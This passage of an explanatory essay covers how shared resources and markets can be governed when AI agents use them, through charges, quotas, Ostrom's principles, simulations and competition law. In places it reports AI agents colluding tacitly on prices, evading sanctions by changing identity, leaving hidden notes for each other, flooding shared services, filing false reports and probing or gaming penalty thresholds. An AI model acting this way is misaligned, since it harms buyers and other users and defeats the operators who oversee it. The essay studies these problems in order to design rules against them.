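Each fleet earns 18 but pays 9 to the authority. It keeps 9, which is less than the 16 it earned with no rule, so the owners will want the money back. If the authority returns 9 to each fleet as a fixed sum, each ends up with 18.

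A quota of 3 units per fleet gives the same result. A would like to draw at least 4.5 units whatever B draws within its quota, so it draws the full 3. A doesn't need to predict B's choice, and there is no money to return.

A charge that is too low helps only partly. At 1 per unit, each fleet draws about 3.67 units and earns about 17.1, including the revenue returned to it as a fixed sum.

The refund can also undo the charge. If the authority returns the money in proportion to use, each fleet gets back what it paid, and both go back to drawing 4. Splitting the revenue equally cancels half the charge. A fleet that pays 3 for an extra unit gets 1.50 of it back, so each fleet draws 3.5. This error would be tiny with a hundred fleets but is serious with two. One solution is to give each fleet what the other paid, since neither can then raise its refund by drawing more.

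Either rule would be a mistake if A and B were sellers, because it would give them a cartel's price at the buyers' expense.

### What each rule needs to know

The authority has to measure how much each fleet draws, whether it charges the fleet or limits it to 3 units. To set a quota, it also has to know how much use the resource can sustain. To set a charge, it has to know how much an extra unit drawn reduces the other fleets' yield. The table shows what happens if conditions change and the authority adjusts neither the quota nor the charge. The yield per unit is normally 12 minus the total drawn, but it is 9 minus the total in a poor season and 15 minus the total in a good one.

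| | Best total | Total with a quota of 3 each | Total with a charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal season | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Poor season | 4.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Good season | 7.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Normal season, price of fish doubles | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The charge works better as the seasons change, because the fleets themselves respond to a poor yield. But when fish become more valuable, a charge of 3 no longer covers the harm, while the quota still holds the total at 6. A quota is therefore safer if exceeding a certain total would destroy the resource, provided someone keeps the limit up to date.

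A charge also works only if the systems respond sensibly to it. The electricity agents overdrew a reserve that they had a selfish reason to preserve, so they might misjudge a charge too. A quota built into the reserve's software would have limited them however they reasoned.

There is little evidence on how AI agents respond to charges. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) modelled households that could farm or fish, and varied the charge, meaning the share of an activity's social cost that was deducted from a household's payoff. Without a charge, the economy collapsed into a single activity, and neither switching language models nor instructing them to behave altruistically prevented this. With a charge for a quarter or all of the social cost, farming and fishing both survived. However, the simulation built the charge into the payoffs from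 which it calculated an equilibrium, so the result doesn't show that a language model would respond correctly to being charged.

### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared commons that lasted with commons that failed, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. Five concern the everyday use of a resource: clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, monitoring, graduated sanctions, and a say for the people affected by the rules. The others are cheap ways to settle disputes, outside recognition of the users' right to organise, and several layers of organisation for large systems. Unlike software agents, the people Ostrom studied had usually lived near each other for years.

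A commons has clear boundaries if everyone knows who may use it and how much of it there is. Computers make such boundaries easier to enforce, since a server can turn away any program without valid credentials. But agents, unlike villagers, can be copied in seconds. Suppose A's owner evades the quota of 3 by launching a second copy that draws 1.5 units. The owner then earns 20.25, the same as with no quota, and B's owner drops to 13.5. Limits should therefore apply to owners rather than agents. A charge per unit is harder to evade by copying, because the owner pays for every unit whichever copy draws it, but a fixed refund for each agent would reward owners for launching more copies.

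Rules that fit local conditions carry over well to software. Törbel's limit on cows was roughly a quota that varied with how much hay each household could store. Software can adjust a limit far more often, for example by lowering every user's allowance as a server fills up.

Monitoring is easy if every use passes through one program that keeps a log. In the Turkish fishery of Alanya, which Ostrom described, fishers took turns at the good spots, so whoever was entitled to a spot that day would notice an intruder. Agents may not notice when someone else uses their share, and people are too slow to watch for them. If agents flood a job queue, as Anthropic's did, a person who checks the log every morning will find out too late to prevent the damage, so software has to apply the limit as requests arrive.

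Graduated sanctions start mild and become harsher if the offence is repeated. They give someone who made an honest mistake a chance to stop, but they only work if the offender keeps the same identity. On the German wikis, some agents changed their names and most lasted about an hour, so a warning to one would not have deterred the next. A penalty also has to take away something the agent values. An agent whose objective is to pass one test has no reason to avoid a fine next week, but its owner does.

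Letting those affected help make the rules is the hardest principle to apply to AI agents. If each agent had one vote, an owner could win by making copies. It is also unclear why agents should vote at all, since the people who depend on the fish or the server are the agents' owners and customers. Researchers have nevertheless tried letting agents help make the rules.

### Agents that elect leaders or write laws

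*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) added elections to GovSim, the simulation in which language models share a resource. In each of up to six cycles, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still chose its own harvest in private.

Groups with elections harvested 55 per cent more in total than groups with no leader and lasted more than twice as long. Voting may not explain the whole difference, because some of the candidates had instructions to care about the group and harvested less themselves, whereas the groups without leaders had no such members. In one test, with GPT-4o and honest communication, groups of eight lasted 5.8 cycles on average under a permanent leader who cared about the group, 4.5 under elected leaders and 1.1 under a permanent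 competitive leader. Catches were also more equal under the permanent leader who cared about the group than with elections. The main benefit of elections may be that a group can remove a bad leader.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents pass binding laws, whereas Faulkner and colleagues' agents could ignore the winner. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units a round to stay in the game. They wrote laws as short programs, which a checker tested and the agents voted on. Laws that passed ran automatically in every later round and could cap catches, impose penalties, move money or expel a member.

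When there was enough fish for everyone, 75 per cent of groups with laws completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without laws. This difference was no longer significant once Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When the fishery shrank until it could feed only four agents, laws made almost no difference, as 2.5 per cent of groups succeeded with them and none succeeded without them.

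The agents proposed laws that would have reduced the number of agents to feed, but voted nearly all of them down. Laws that would visibly expel a particular agent made up 17 per cent of proposals, and fewer than 2 per cent of them passed. Rehm then put one such law to repeated votes. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent that would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would come later. Voters who saw the full program still responded to this difference.

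Starting with a treasury of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, mostly because agents voted to share the money and no longer needed to expel anyone. This fits the harbour example, where fleet owners had good reason to reject a charge until the authority returned the money. Users are more likely to accept a limit if the rule also compensates those who lose from it.

### The MIT fishing study

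For decades, John Sterman of MIT has run a game called Fishbanks, in which teams of people manage fishing companies that share an ocean. The fish usually run out within five or six rounds. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), an MIT Media Lab article, describes the same game played by six identical AI agents, each trying to maximise its catch over 35 rounds.

The study compared two ways for agents to communicate. In the first, agents told each other what they had decided and why. In the second, the Ripple Effect Protocol, each agent also said how its decision would change if conditions changed. For example, an agent might say it could keep its fleet small if others did the same. Software running beside each agent combined these statements into a few shared values that informed the agent's next decision.

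Both groups overfished at first and drove their stocks from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The agents that only exchanged decisions and reasons cut back at different times, so whenever their stock began to recover, some agent fished it back down. It ended at 29 fish. The agents with the protocol cut back at about the same time, and their stock recovered to 701. They caught 4,480 fish and earned $44,100, compared with 3,454 fish and $25,324 for the other group. Their profit was 74 per cent higher on a catch only 30 per cent larger, presumably because they sent out fewer boats when there were few fish to catch.

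Both groups could talk, so the study doesn't show how agents would have done without communicating. It also didn't test an enforced quota or a charge. Chopra doesn't report how many times the experiment was run. Even in the better group, the stock recovered to less than a third of its original size.

An earlier test was less encouraging. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) ran five trials in which 12 agents played for eight seasons. On average, the protocol kept the stock above a critical level for two seasons longer, but the fish still ran out. These agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a fairly old model, and the larger group may also have made coordination harder.

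In that paper, the shared value for the fishing game was a sustainable quota, so the protocol resembles a quota that the agents work out together and nobody enforces. Some of the benefit may come simply from giving every agent a number to aim for. GovSim's agents also preserved their resource for longer when each was told a safe limit, without any messages between agents. Testing a third group that received a fixed recommended quota but no statements from other agents would show how much the statements add.

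An unenforced quota also depends on honesty. Chopra and colleagues assumed that agents don't misreport, but a greedy company could promise to limit its catch, wait for the others to hold back, and then send out its whole fleet.

### Computing time, storage and interfaces

Agents also deplete digital resources. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes users competing for memory on the same processors as a computational tragedy of the commons, because each user makes the others wait. It recommends charging users for the delays they cause, similar to the harbour authority's charge.

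Agents can waste a lot of work when a shared service is overloaded. *HiveMind* (2026) notes that a coding agent may make dozens of calls to a language model in one session, each depending on the last, and typically can't recover if a call fails. It proposes borrowing from operating systems, which limit each program's memory and processor time.

It also points to the rule that computers use to share internet connections. Each sender slowly raises its rate and cuts it sharply when data starts to go missing. Suppose two agents send 10 and 2 requests a second to a service that can handle 12. Each adds 1, bringing the total to 14, so the service refuses some requests and both agents halve their rates, to 5.5 and 1.5. The gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4 and halves again at each later cut. The agents approach equal shares without exchanging a message, but only if both follow the rule. If one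 never cuts its rate, it will crowd out the other.

An operator can give each owner a separate allocation of computing time, storage and requests instead of relying on good behaviour. This also makes secret coordination harder because, as Lampson pointed out, one program can signal to another by changing the load on a machine they share. The drawback is that one owner's allocation may sit idle while another's is used up.

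Storage needs different rules, because the danger there is often what agents leave behind for one another. Three rules can limit this:

- **Write permissions.** An agent that only needs to install software should be able to read from a package store but not add files to it.
- **Expiry.** Deleting files after a few hours stops one group of agents from leaving notes for the next. It does little about agents that work at the same time, like those that attacked Hugging Face.
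- **Separate areas.** If agents must write files, each can have a folder that the others can't open or list.

These rules also block useful cooperation. Coding agents working on the same project need to read each other's changes, so the operator has to decide which files they should share and keep the rest separate.

Every allocation and every set of credentials should have a named person or organisation responsible for it. If hundreds of agents use the same password, as they did on OpenAI's package store, the operator may be able to see from the log that an agent left a message but not whose agent it was. With a named owner, the operator can apply one limit to all the agent copies that owner runs, and can bill the owner even after the agents have stopped running.

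### Who enforces the rules?

A sceptic might object that rules have to be enforced, and that users who can't be trusted to limit their own use of a resource can't be trusted to do the work of catching and punishing those who overuse it.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with seven agents that each received 20 tokens a round and could put them into a common fund. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. If all seven join, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only about 4.6, so it gains 15.4 by keeping them. The other six can cancel that gain by spending just over 5 tokens between them. If this makes the free rider start contributing, each of the six gains 4.6 tokens a round, but each does better if the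 others pay for the punishment.

Some of these older models cooperated anyway. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment the study was based on, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed 5.4. The most cooperative models hardly punished anyone, so their success is weak evidence about whether agents will enforce rules. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the option to punish did not increase cooperation because the models punished the wrong agents. Among people, the same option raises contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens.

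Agents can also misuse enforcement. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report rule-breakers in three simulated settings, including a fishery, where half the agents were prone to break rules. When any report led to immediate removal, false reports often removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, agents told to win at all costs made so many false reports that most of the group had been removed within three rounds.

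Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent remedy gave each report a weight based on the reporter's record and had a language model check the accused. If an agent has made *v* valid and *f* false reports, its weight is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *k* sets how severely false reports count. With *k* = 3, a new agent starts at 0.67, falls to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. This is a graduated sanction on the people's informants, so to speak: an honest mistake costs an agent some influence but never its place. The method came first or second among five in 11 of 12 tests. It requires agents to keep their identities, though, and someone has to run the checker.

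Enforcement is a problem of its own, as the sceptic says, but it can be a smaller one. The fleets in the example together gain 4 a round from a working rule, so they can afford an inspector who costs less than that. The inspector also has to catch cheats often enough. A fleet gains 2.25 by drawing 4.5 instead of 3. If the inspector catches half of all cheats, a fine of 4.50 cancels that gain on average. If the inspector catches one in ten, the fine has to be 22.50, which is more than the fleet earns in a round.

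Written rules may achieve very little without enforcement. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban on collusion in agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement in simulated markets, while a system that detected violations and imposed penalties cut severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs.

Software can often prevent violations of the rules for a digital resource, instead of punishing them afterwards. A server can refuse a request that exceeds a user's limit, whereas a harbour authority has to find out that a fleet exceeded its catch limit. The users don't have to police each other, but they have to trust whoever runs the server. Having another AI system run it doesn't remove the need for trust. *Kami of the Commons* (2026), a speculative design study, imagines AI stewards for shared resources and concludes that the stewards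 would themselves need to be governed.

When the agents' owners don't run the resource, enforcement may fall to someone who never agreed to do it. The agents on the German wikis used up other people's storage and attention, and the moderator had to find and delete their pages one by one.

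## Rules for markets in which algorithms set prices

A market needs different rules from a fishery, because a per-unit charge or a quota would help two sellers restrict supply. The rules should aim to make price cuts profitable. On many online marketplaces, the company that runs the site can do this itself because it decides which offers buyers see.

### Steering buyers towards cheaper sellers

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) compares two ways a platform can steer buyers, both in theory and with simulated Q-learning sellers like those of Calvano and colleagues. Under the first, the *lowest-price rule*, the platform shows buyers only the cheapest offers in each round.

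If sellers compete, they cut their prices to cost in order to be shown. But patient sellers can live with the rule by all charging the same high price and letting the platform pick among them at random. Suppose the platform shows one of *n* sellers. Each then earns 1/*n* of the monopoly profit π on average. A seller that undercuts takes all of π once and nothing afterwards, because its rivals drop to cost. Collusion can last if

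π/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For two sellers, the threshold is only 0.5. If the sellers collude fully, the rule lowers the price a little, but buyers lose more from having less choice than they gain from the lower price.

The second rule, called the *head-start rule* here, also takes past prices into account. A seller that wins the display keeps it in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 6, and 100 buyers will each pay up to 10 for a product that costs nothing to make. Two sellers that collude at 10 earn an average of 500 each per round. If seller A instead charges 9.90, it wins the display and can then lower its price to 6. Seller B can't undercut 6 by more than 6 without paying people to take the product, so A earns 600 in every later round. A therefore gains by breaking the collusion, however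 patient it is. B has the same incentive, so in theory both compete for the display at the start and the price falls to cost.

The rule works by making it harder for a rival to punish a price cut. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, cutting the price was unprofitable because the rival immediately cut its own price in response. Under this rule, the rival's response has no effect unless it is very large.

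The figures below come from detailed simulations in Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), a working paper with the same title. The set-up largely followed that of Calvano and colleagues, with two sellers and a discount factor of 0.95. The platform steered a share of buyers to a single offer, and the rest saw both. In the table, the lowest-price rule applies to all buyers. The head-start rule applies to the share that worked best, 96 per cent in one column and 99 per cent in the other. The buyers' gain includes the value of having a choice.

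| | Quite different products | Close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium price | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Price with no rule | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Lowest-price rule: change in price | −7% | −8% |
| Lowest-price rule: change in buyers' gain | −7% | +35% |
| Head-start rule: change in price | −18% | −15% |
| Head-start rule: change in buyers' gain | +25% | +75% |

The head-start rule is clearly better in both columns, although neither rule brought the prices of close substitutes anywhere near equilibrium. The working paper also reports results for 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, this time with 70 per cent of buyers steered. With quite different products, buyers gained in 13 per cent of the combinations under the lowest-price rule and 68 per cent under the head-start rule. With three sellers, the figures were 0 and 98 per cent.

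The simulations differed from the theory in some details. In theory, a larger margin should never hurt buyers once it is big enough, but in the simulations their gain peaked and then fell as the margin grew. Steering every buyer to one offer also undid much of the benefit. In both cases, a seller's profit stops depending on its price over a wide range, so the algorithm can't learn which prices in that range are better. Buyers gained more when sellers kept track of who held the display, by up to 50 per cent when the products were quite different. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a platform may want to explain its rule to the people who write the pricing software.

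A bigger worry is that the head-start rule may fail when sellers are very patient. In theory it works for any discount factor, but in the simulations with quite different products it helped buyers at every value tested except the highest, 0.99. A seller that resets its prices daily has a discount factor even closer to 1. The failure may come from how Q-learning handles a long horizon rather than from the rule itself, but the rule is supposed to be needed precisely when sellers are this patient.

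The platform also has to want lower prices. A platform that charges a fee per unit gains when sales rise, but one that takes a share of revenue may lose. The *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) shows that it does lose if it cares only about its fees and the sellers' costs are close to zero. Lower prices might offset this by attracting more shoppers. In the working paper's simulations of the head-start rule, revenue broke even if the number of customers rose by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the buyers' gain when the products were close substitutes, and by 2 per cent when they were quite different.

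A head start can also keep out a newcomer whose costs are lower, but not lower by more than the margin. One variant in the supplement deals with this by cancelling the head start at random from time to time. Another shows several sellers at once, which would give buyers more choice, but its guarantee is weak. With the demand used for the working paper's quite different products, the condition for showing two sellers holds only if about 6,000 are competing for the places. (It is a sufficient condition, so two places might work with fewer sellers.)

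A real intervention suggests that variety can fall in practice too. According to MSI's *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?*, British regulation of Amazon's recommendations increased price competition mainly in lower-rated niche markets, and reduced variety and purchases overall. However, that regulation addressed Amazon's favouring of its own offers, not collusion.

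### Letting the platform learn the rule

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to search for a good rule instead of writing one by hand. They had in mind something like Amazon's "buy box", the part of a product page that promotes particular offers.

In one proposed design, the platform sets a price threshold in each round and shows buyers all the sellers priced at or below it. If the threshold is just above cost, then in theory all sellers stay visible and charge a competitive price, so buyers keep their choice. But the platform has to know the sellers' cost. If that cost rises from 1 to 1.10 while the threshold stays at 1.05, nobody can sell without a loss.

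The learning algorithm was meant to find thresholds that cope with such surprises. In each training episode, the platform applied a rule and received no reward while Q-learning sellers adapted to it. Once the sellers stopped learning, the platform received a reward equal to the buyers' gain. The delay matters because a rule that works well at first may work badly after sellers adapt.

Brero and colleagues report that the learned rules beat the handwritten ones from the 2020 working paper and continued to work when sellers' costs or behavior changed. Training also succeeded when the platform had only the information a real marketplace would have. These results are early, and all come from simulations. Brero and colleagues also describe an attempt by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin to use a learning regulator to curb collusion in an electricity market. The attempt left people worse off than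 the collusion had.

### Hiding, delaying and freezing prices

A market's designer can also change what sellers learn about each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys the tools regulators use against collusion among people and suggests equivalents for AI. Most of the suggestions are untested, so it helps to check them against the experiments described earlier.

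Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others before they can react. But if the same bidders meet again and learn the result, they can punish the member who undercut them when they next bid. The GPT-4 bidders that Fish and colleagues studied submitted sealed bids, and with one of the two prompts they still bid noticeably less than the item was worth. To prevent punishment, the results have to be secret too, but public buyers often have to publish them to prevent corruption.

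In theory, delaying price data achieves little, because even a punishment that comes years later deters a patient seller from undercutting. Blurring the data also seems to achieve little. Under Keppo and colleagues' formula, a seller that sets prices daily and discounts future profits by 10 per cent a year won't undercut its rival in the two-system example as long as the rival notices undercutting about once in 3,000 rounds. Yet when they hid one seller's past prices from the other, most of the overcharge disappeared for one model. Poor information probably hurts sellers most while they are still finding a common price, which they must do before they can defend it.

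Anonymity, which Idowu and colleagues also list, seems less useful here, because a seller can punish a rival by cutting its own price without knowing the rival's name.

Limiting how often sellers can change prices delays both undercutting and the punishment for it. If two sellers can change prices only once a month, a daily discount factor of 0.9997 becomes a monthly one of about 0.99, still far above the threshold of 0.53. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, must fix their prices for 24 hours at a time. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) that the stations still came to raise prices together on the same day of the week, with BP leading, and that margins grew. The scheme also publishes every station's prices, so Perth doesn't show the effect of a repricing limit alone.

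Hiding prices from rivals is hard because a rival can pose as a buyer. Hiding them may also prevent real buyers from comparing offers. Studies of governments that published prices give some idea of how visible prices affect both rivals and buyers.

In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. They attributed the rise to firms seeing each other's discounts. Concrete buyers were businesses that negotiated their own deals, so they had less to learn from the published prices than the sellers did.

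Chile later put petrol prices online, where drivers as well as stations could use them. Fernando Luco found that stations' margins rose by 9 per cent on average, but rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched the most. Publishing prices therefore seems to help sellers unless enough buyers use the information to shop around. A market designer should first hide information that buyers can't use, and be most reluctant to hide current prices where many buyers compare them.

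The European Commission found such a case in container shipping. According to Idowu and colleagues, shipping lines were announcing non-binding future price rises. Customers couldn't buy at an announced price, but rivals could see the announcement and follow it. The Commission imposed no fine but had the lines stop making these announcements.

Like the head-start rule, a scheme by Banerjee (2023) described in the survey directly targets sellers' punishment of price cuts. An authority promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. If sellers believe the promise, one cuts its price, the others have no reason to punish it, and the authority never pays. According to the survey, however, sellers might instead collude by taking turns to collect the payments.

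### A simulated market with an enforced ban

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties can stop a form of collusion that needs no agreement on price. In each round, two firms decide how much to make of each of two products, and each firm is better at making a different one. They can collude by each making only the product it is better at.

The experiment builds on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total produced. A unit costs a firm 40 to make if it is the better producer of that product and 50 if it isn't. At the one-round equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its best product and 27 of the other, and the price is 63.3. If the firms divide the market completely, each makes 60 units of its best product and none of the other, and the price rises to 70.

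| Per round | Equilibrium | Market divided |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' gain, both products | 2,689 | 1,800 |

Each firm ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs used the same model for both firms, and three used different models. The firms exchanged no messages, but each saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs.

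In the first condition, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program watched the market for four signs: firms changing output together, output that stayed suspiciously similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A second program applied penalties from a published list. A firm first got a warning, then a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Two rounds of better conduct earned a credit that reduced the fine. Every round, both firms' prompts included a notice of their current standing.

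By Lin and colleagues' figures, dividing the market adds 356 to a firm's profit each round. A 35 per cent fine on 1,800 is 630, so it must be imposed in more than half of the rounds in which a firm divides the market to deter the firm. A 100 per cent fine must be imposed in only one such round in five.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score is based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is the baseline because even competing firms make more of what they are good at.

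| | No restraint | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The enforced rules lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written ban lowered it for some, but the score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it warned or penalised a firm in 81 of the 90 runs, so many firms evidently kept testing what the rules would allow.

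The effect is large, but the program punished the same things that the score measures. Firms that learned to stay under its thresholds would score well even if they had found another way to keep output low. Price data would show whether this happened, but prices are not among the main measures. Total profit fell by 16 per cent, but fines account for part of that drop. Firms in the enforced condition also received regular notices about their own conduct, which firms under the written ban did not, so some of the effect may come from the notices rather than the fines.

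Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds and that their test is narrow, with only two firms and no new entrants. A real regulator would also face the problem that a firm concentrating on one product because it has become much better at making it would look just like a firm that has divided the market with a rival.

### What competition law requires

Outside the laboratory, an authority may have no legal grounds to fine two sellers that only react to each other's public prices. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but the Supreme Court stated in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful".

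Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition but don't reach an agreement. But the Court of Justice has long held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment held that similar prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

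Pricing algorithms fit poorly into both systems. Brero and colleagues, citing Calvano and colleagues, consider learned collusion unlikely to break antitrust law, because the algorithms are responding to profits rather than carrying out an agreement. An investigator who searched two such firms would find no message to use as evidence in court.

The legal scholar Donald Turner gave a reason for this gap in 1962. He argued that a court could hardly order firms to ignore their rivals, since any sensible business takes account of them. The design rules described above avoid this difficulty because they change how much a seller earns by cutting its price, so no one has to decide what the seller was thinking.

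Extending the ban on collusion wouldn't cover every way algorithms can raise prices, either. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion, and that a single firm with a better algorithm can start the process.

### Shared pricing tools

Algorithmic pricing is easier to challenge in law when competitors use the same tool. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company private data about their leases and that the software used those data to recommend rents to all of them. In the terms used earlier, the landlords allegedly had a shared environment that renters couldn't see into.

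The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025, subject to a court's approval. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Under the proposal, the software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data once the data are at least 12 months old, but it may not use them to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that held back price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

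These terms address the data and the tool's bias towards higher prices. They bind only RealPage, and landlords can still use the same software and feed it publicly available rents.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The definition doesn't distinguish between public and private data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting a price it recommends. It doesn't otherwise ban these algorithms.

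AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law. A plaintiff has to plausibly allege an agreement, but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps plaintiffs most when competitors' prices move together and the evidence of an agreement, if any exists, is inside their software. AB 325 doesn't make independent action unlawful.

European law can also cover the use of a shared tool. In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice considered Lithuanian travel agencies whose common booking system had capped online discounts at 3 per cent. The system's administrator had announced the cap in a message to the agencies. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. Without such a message, two agencies whose own programs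 had each settled on 3 per cent would have been in a much stronger position.

The table sets these rules beside the routes by which sellers can end up with high prices.

| Rule | Messages | Shared pricing tool | Visible prices | Similar systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU bans on collusion | Yes | If there is an agreement or concerted practice | Not alone | Not alone |
| RealPage settlement | Limits talk at the company's own meetings | Recent private data and some features | No | No |
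| AB 325 | Easier to sue | If there is an agreement or coercion | Not alone | Not alone |
| Hiding or blurring prices | No | No | Yes | No |
| Head-start rule | Makes a secret agreement harder to keep | The same, if users can ignore the tool | Yes | Untested |
| Penalties for market outcomes | If the outcome shows it | If the outcome shows it | Yes | If the outcome shows it |

The last column has the fewest entries. Suppose two shops separately buy the same language model, give it the same innocent instructions and both end up charging too much. If each feeds the model the other's prices, they may well be using a common pricing algorithm as California defines it, but nobody has agreed to anything or coerced anyone. Nor have sellers whose price trials happened to move together. A rule based only on outcomes could cover both cases, but whoever enforces it has to know what the competitive price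 would have been. Researchers could calculate that price in the simulations, but a regulator has to estimate it from costs that the sellers have an incentive to overstate.
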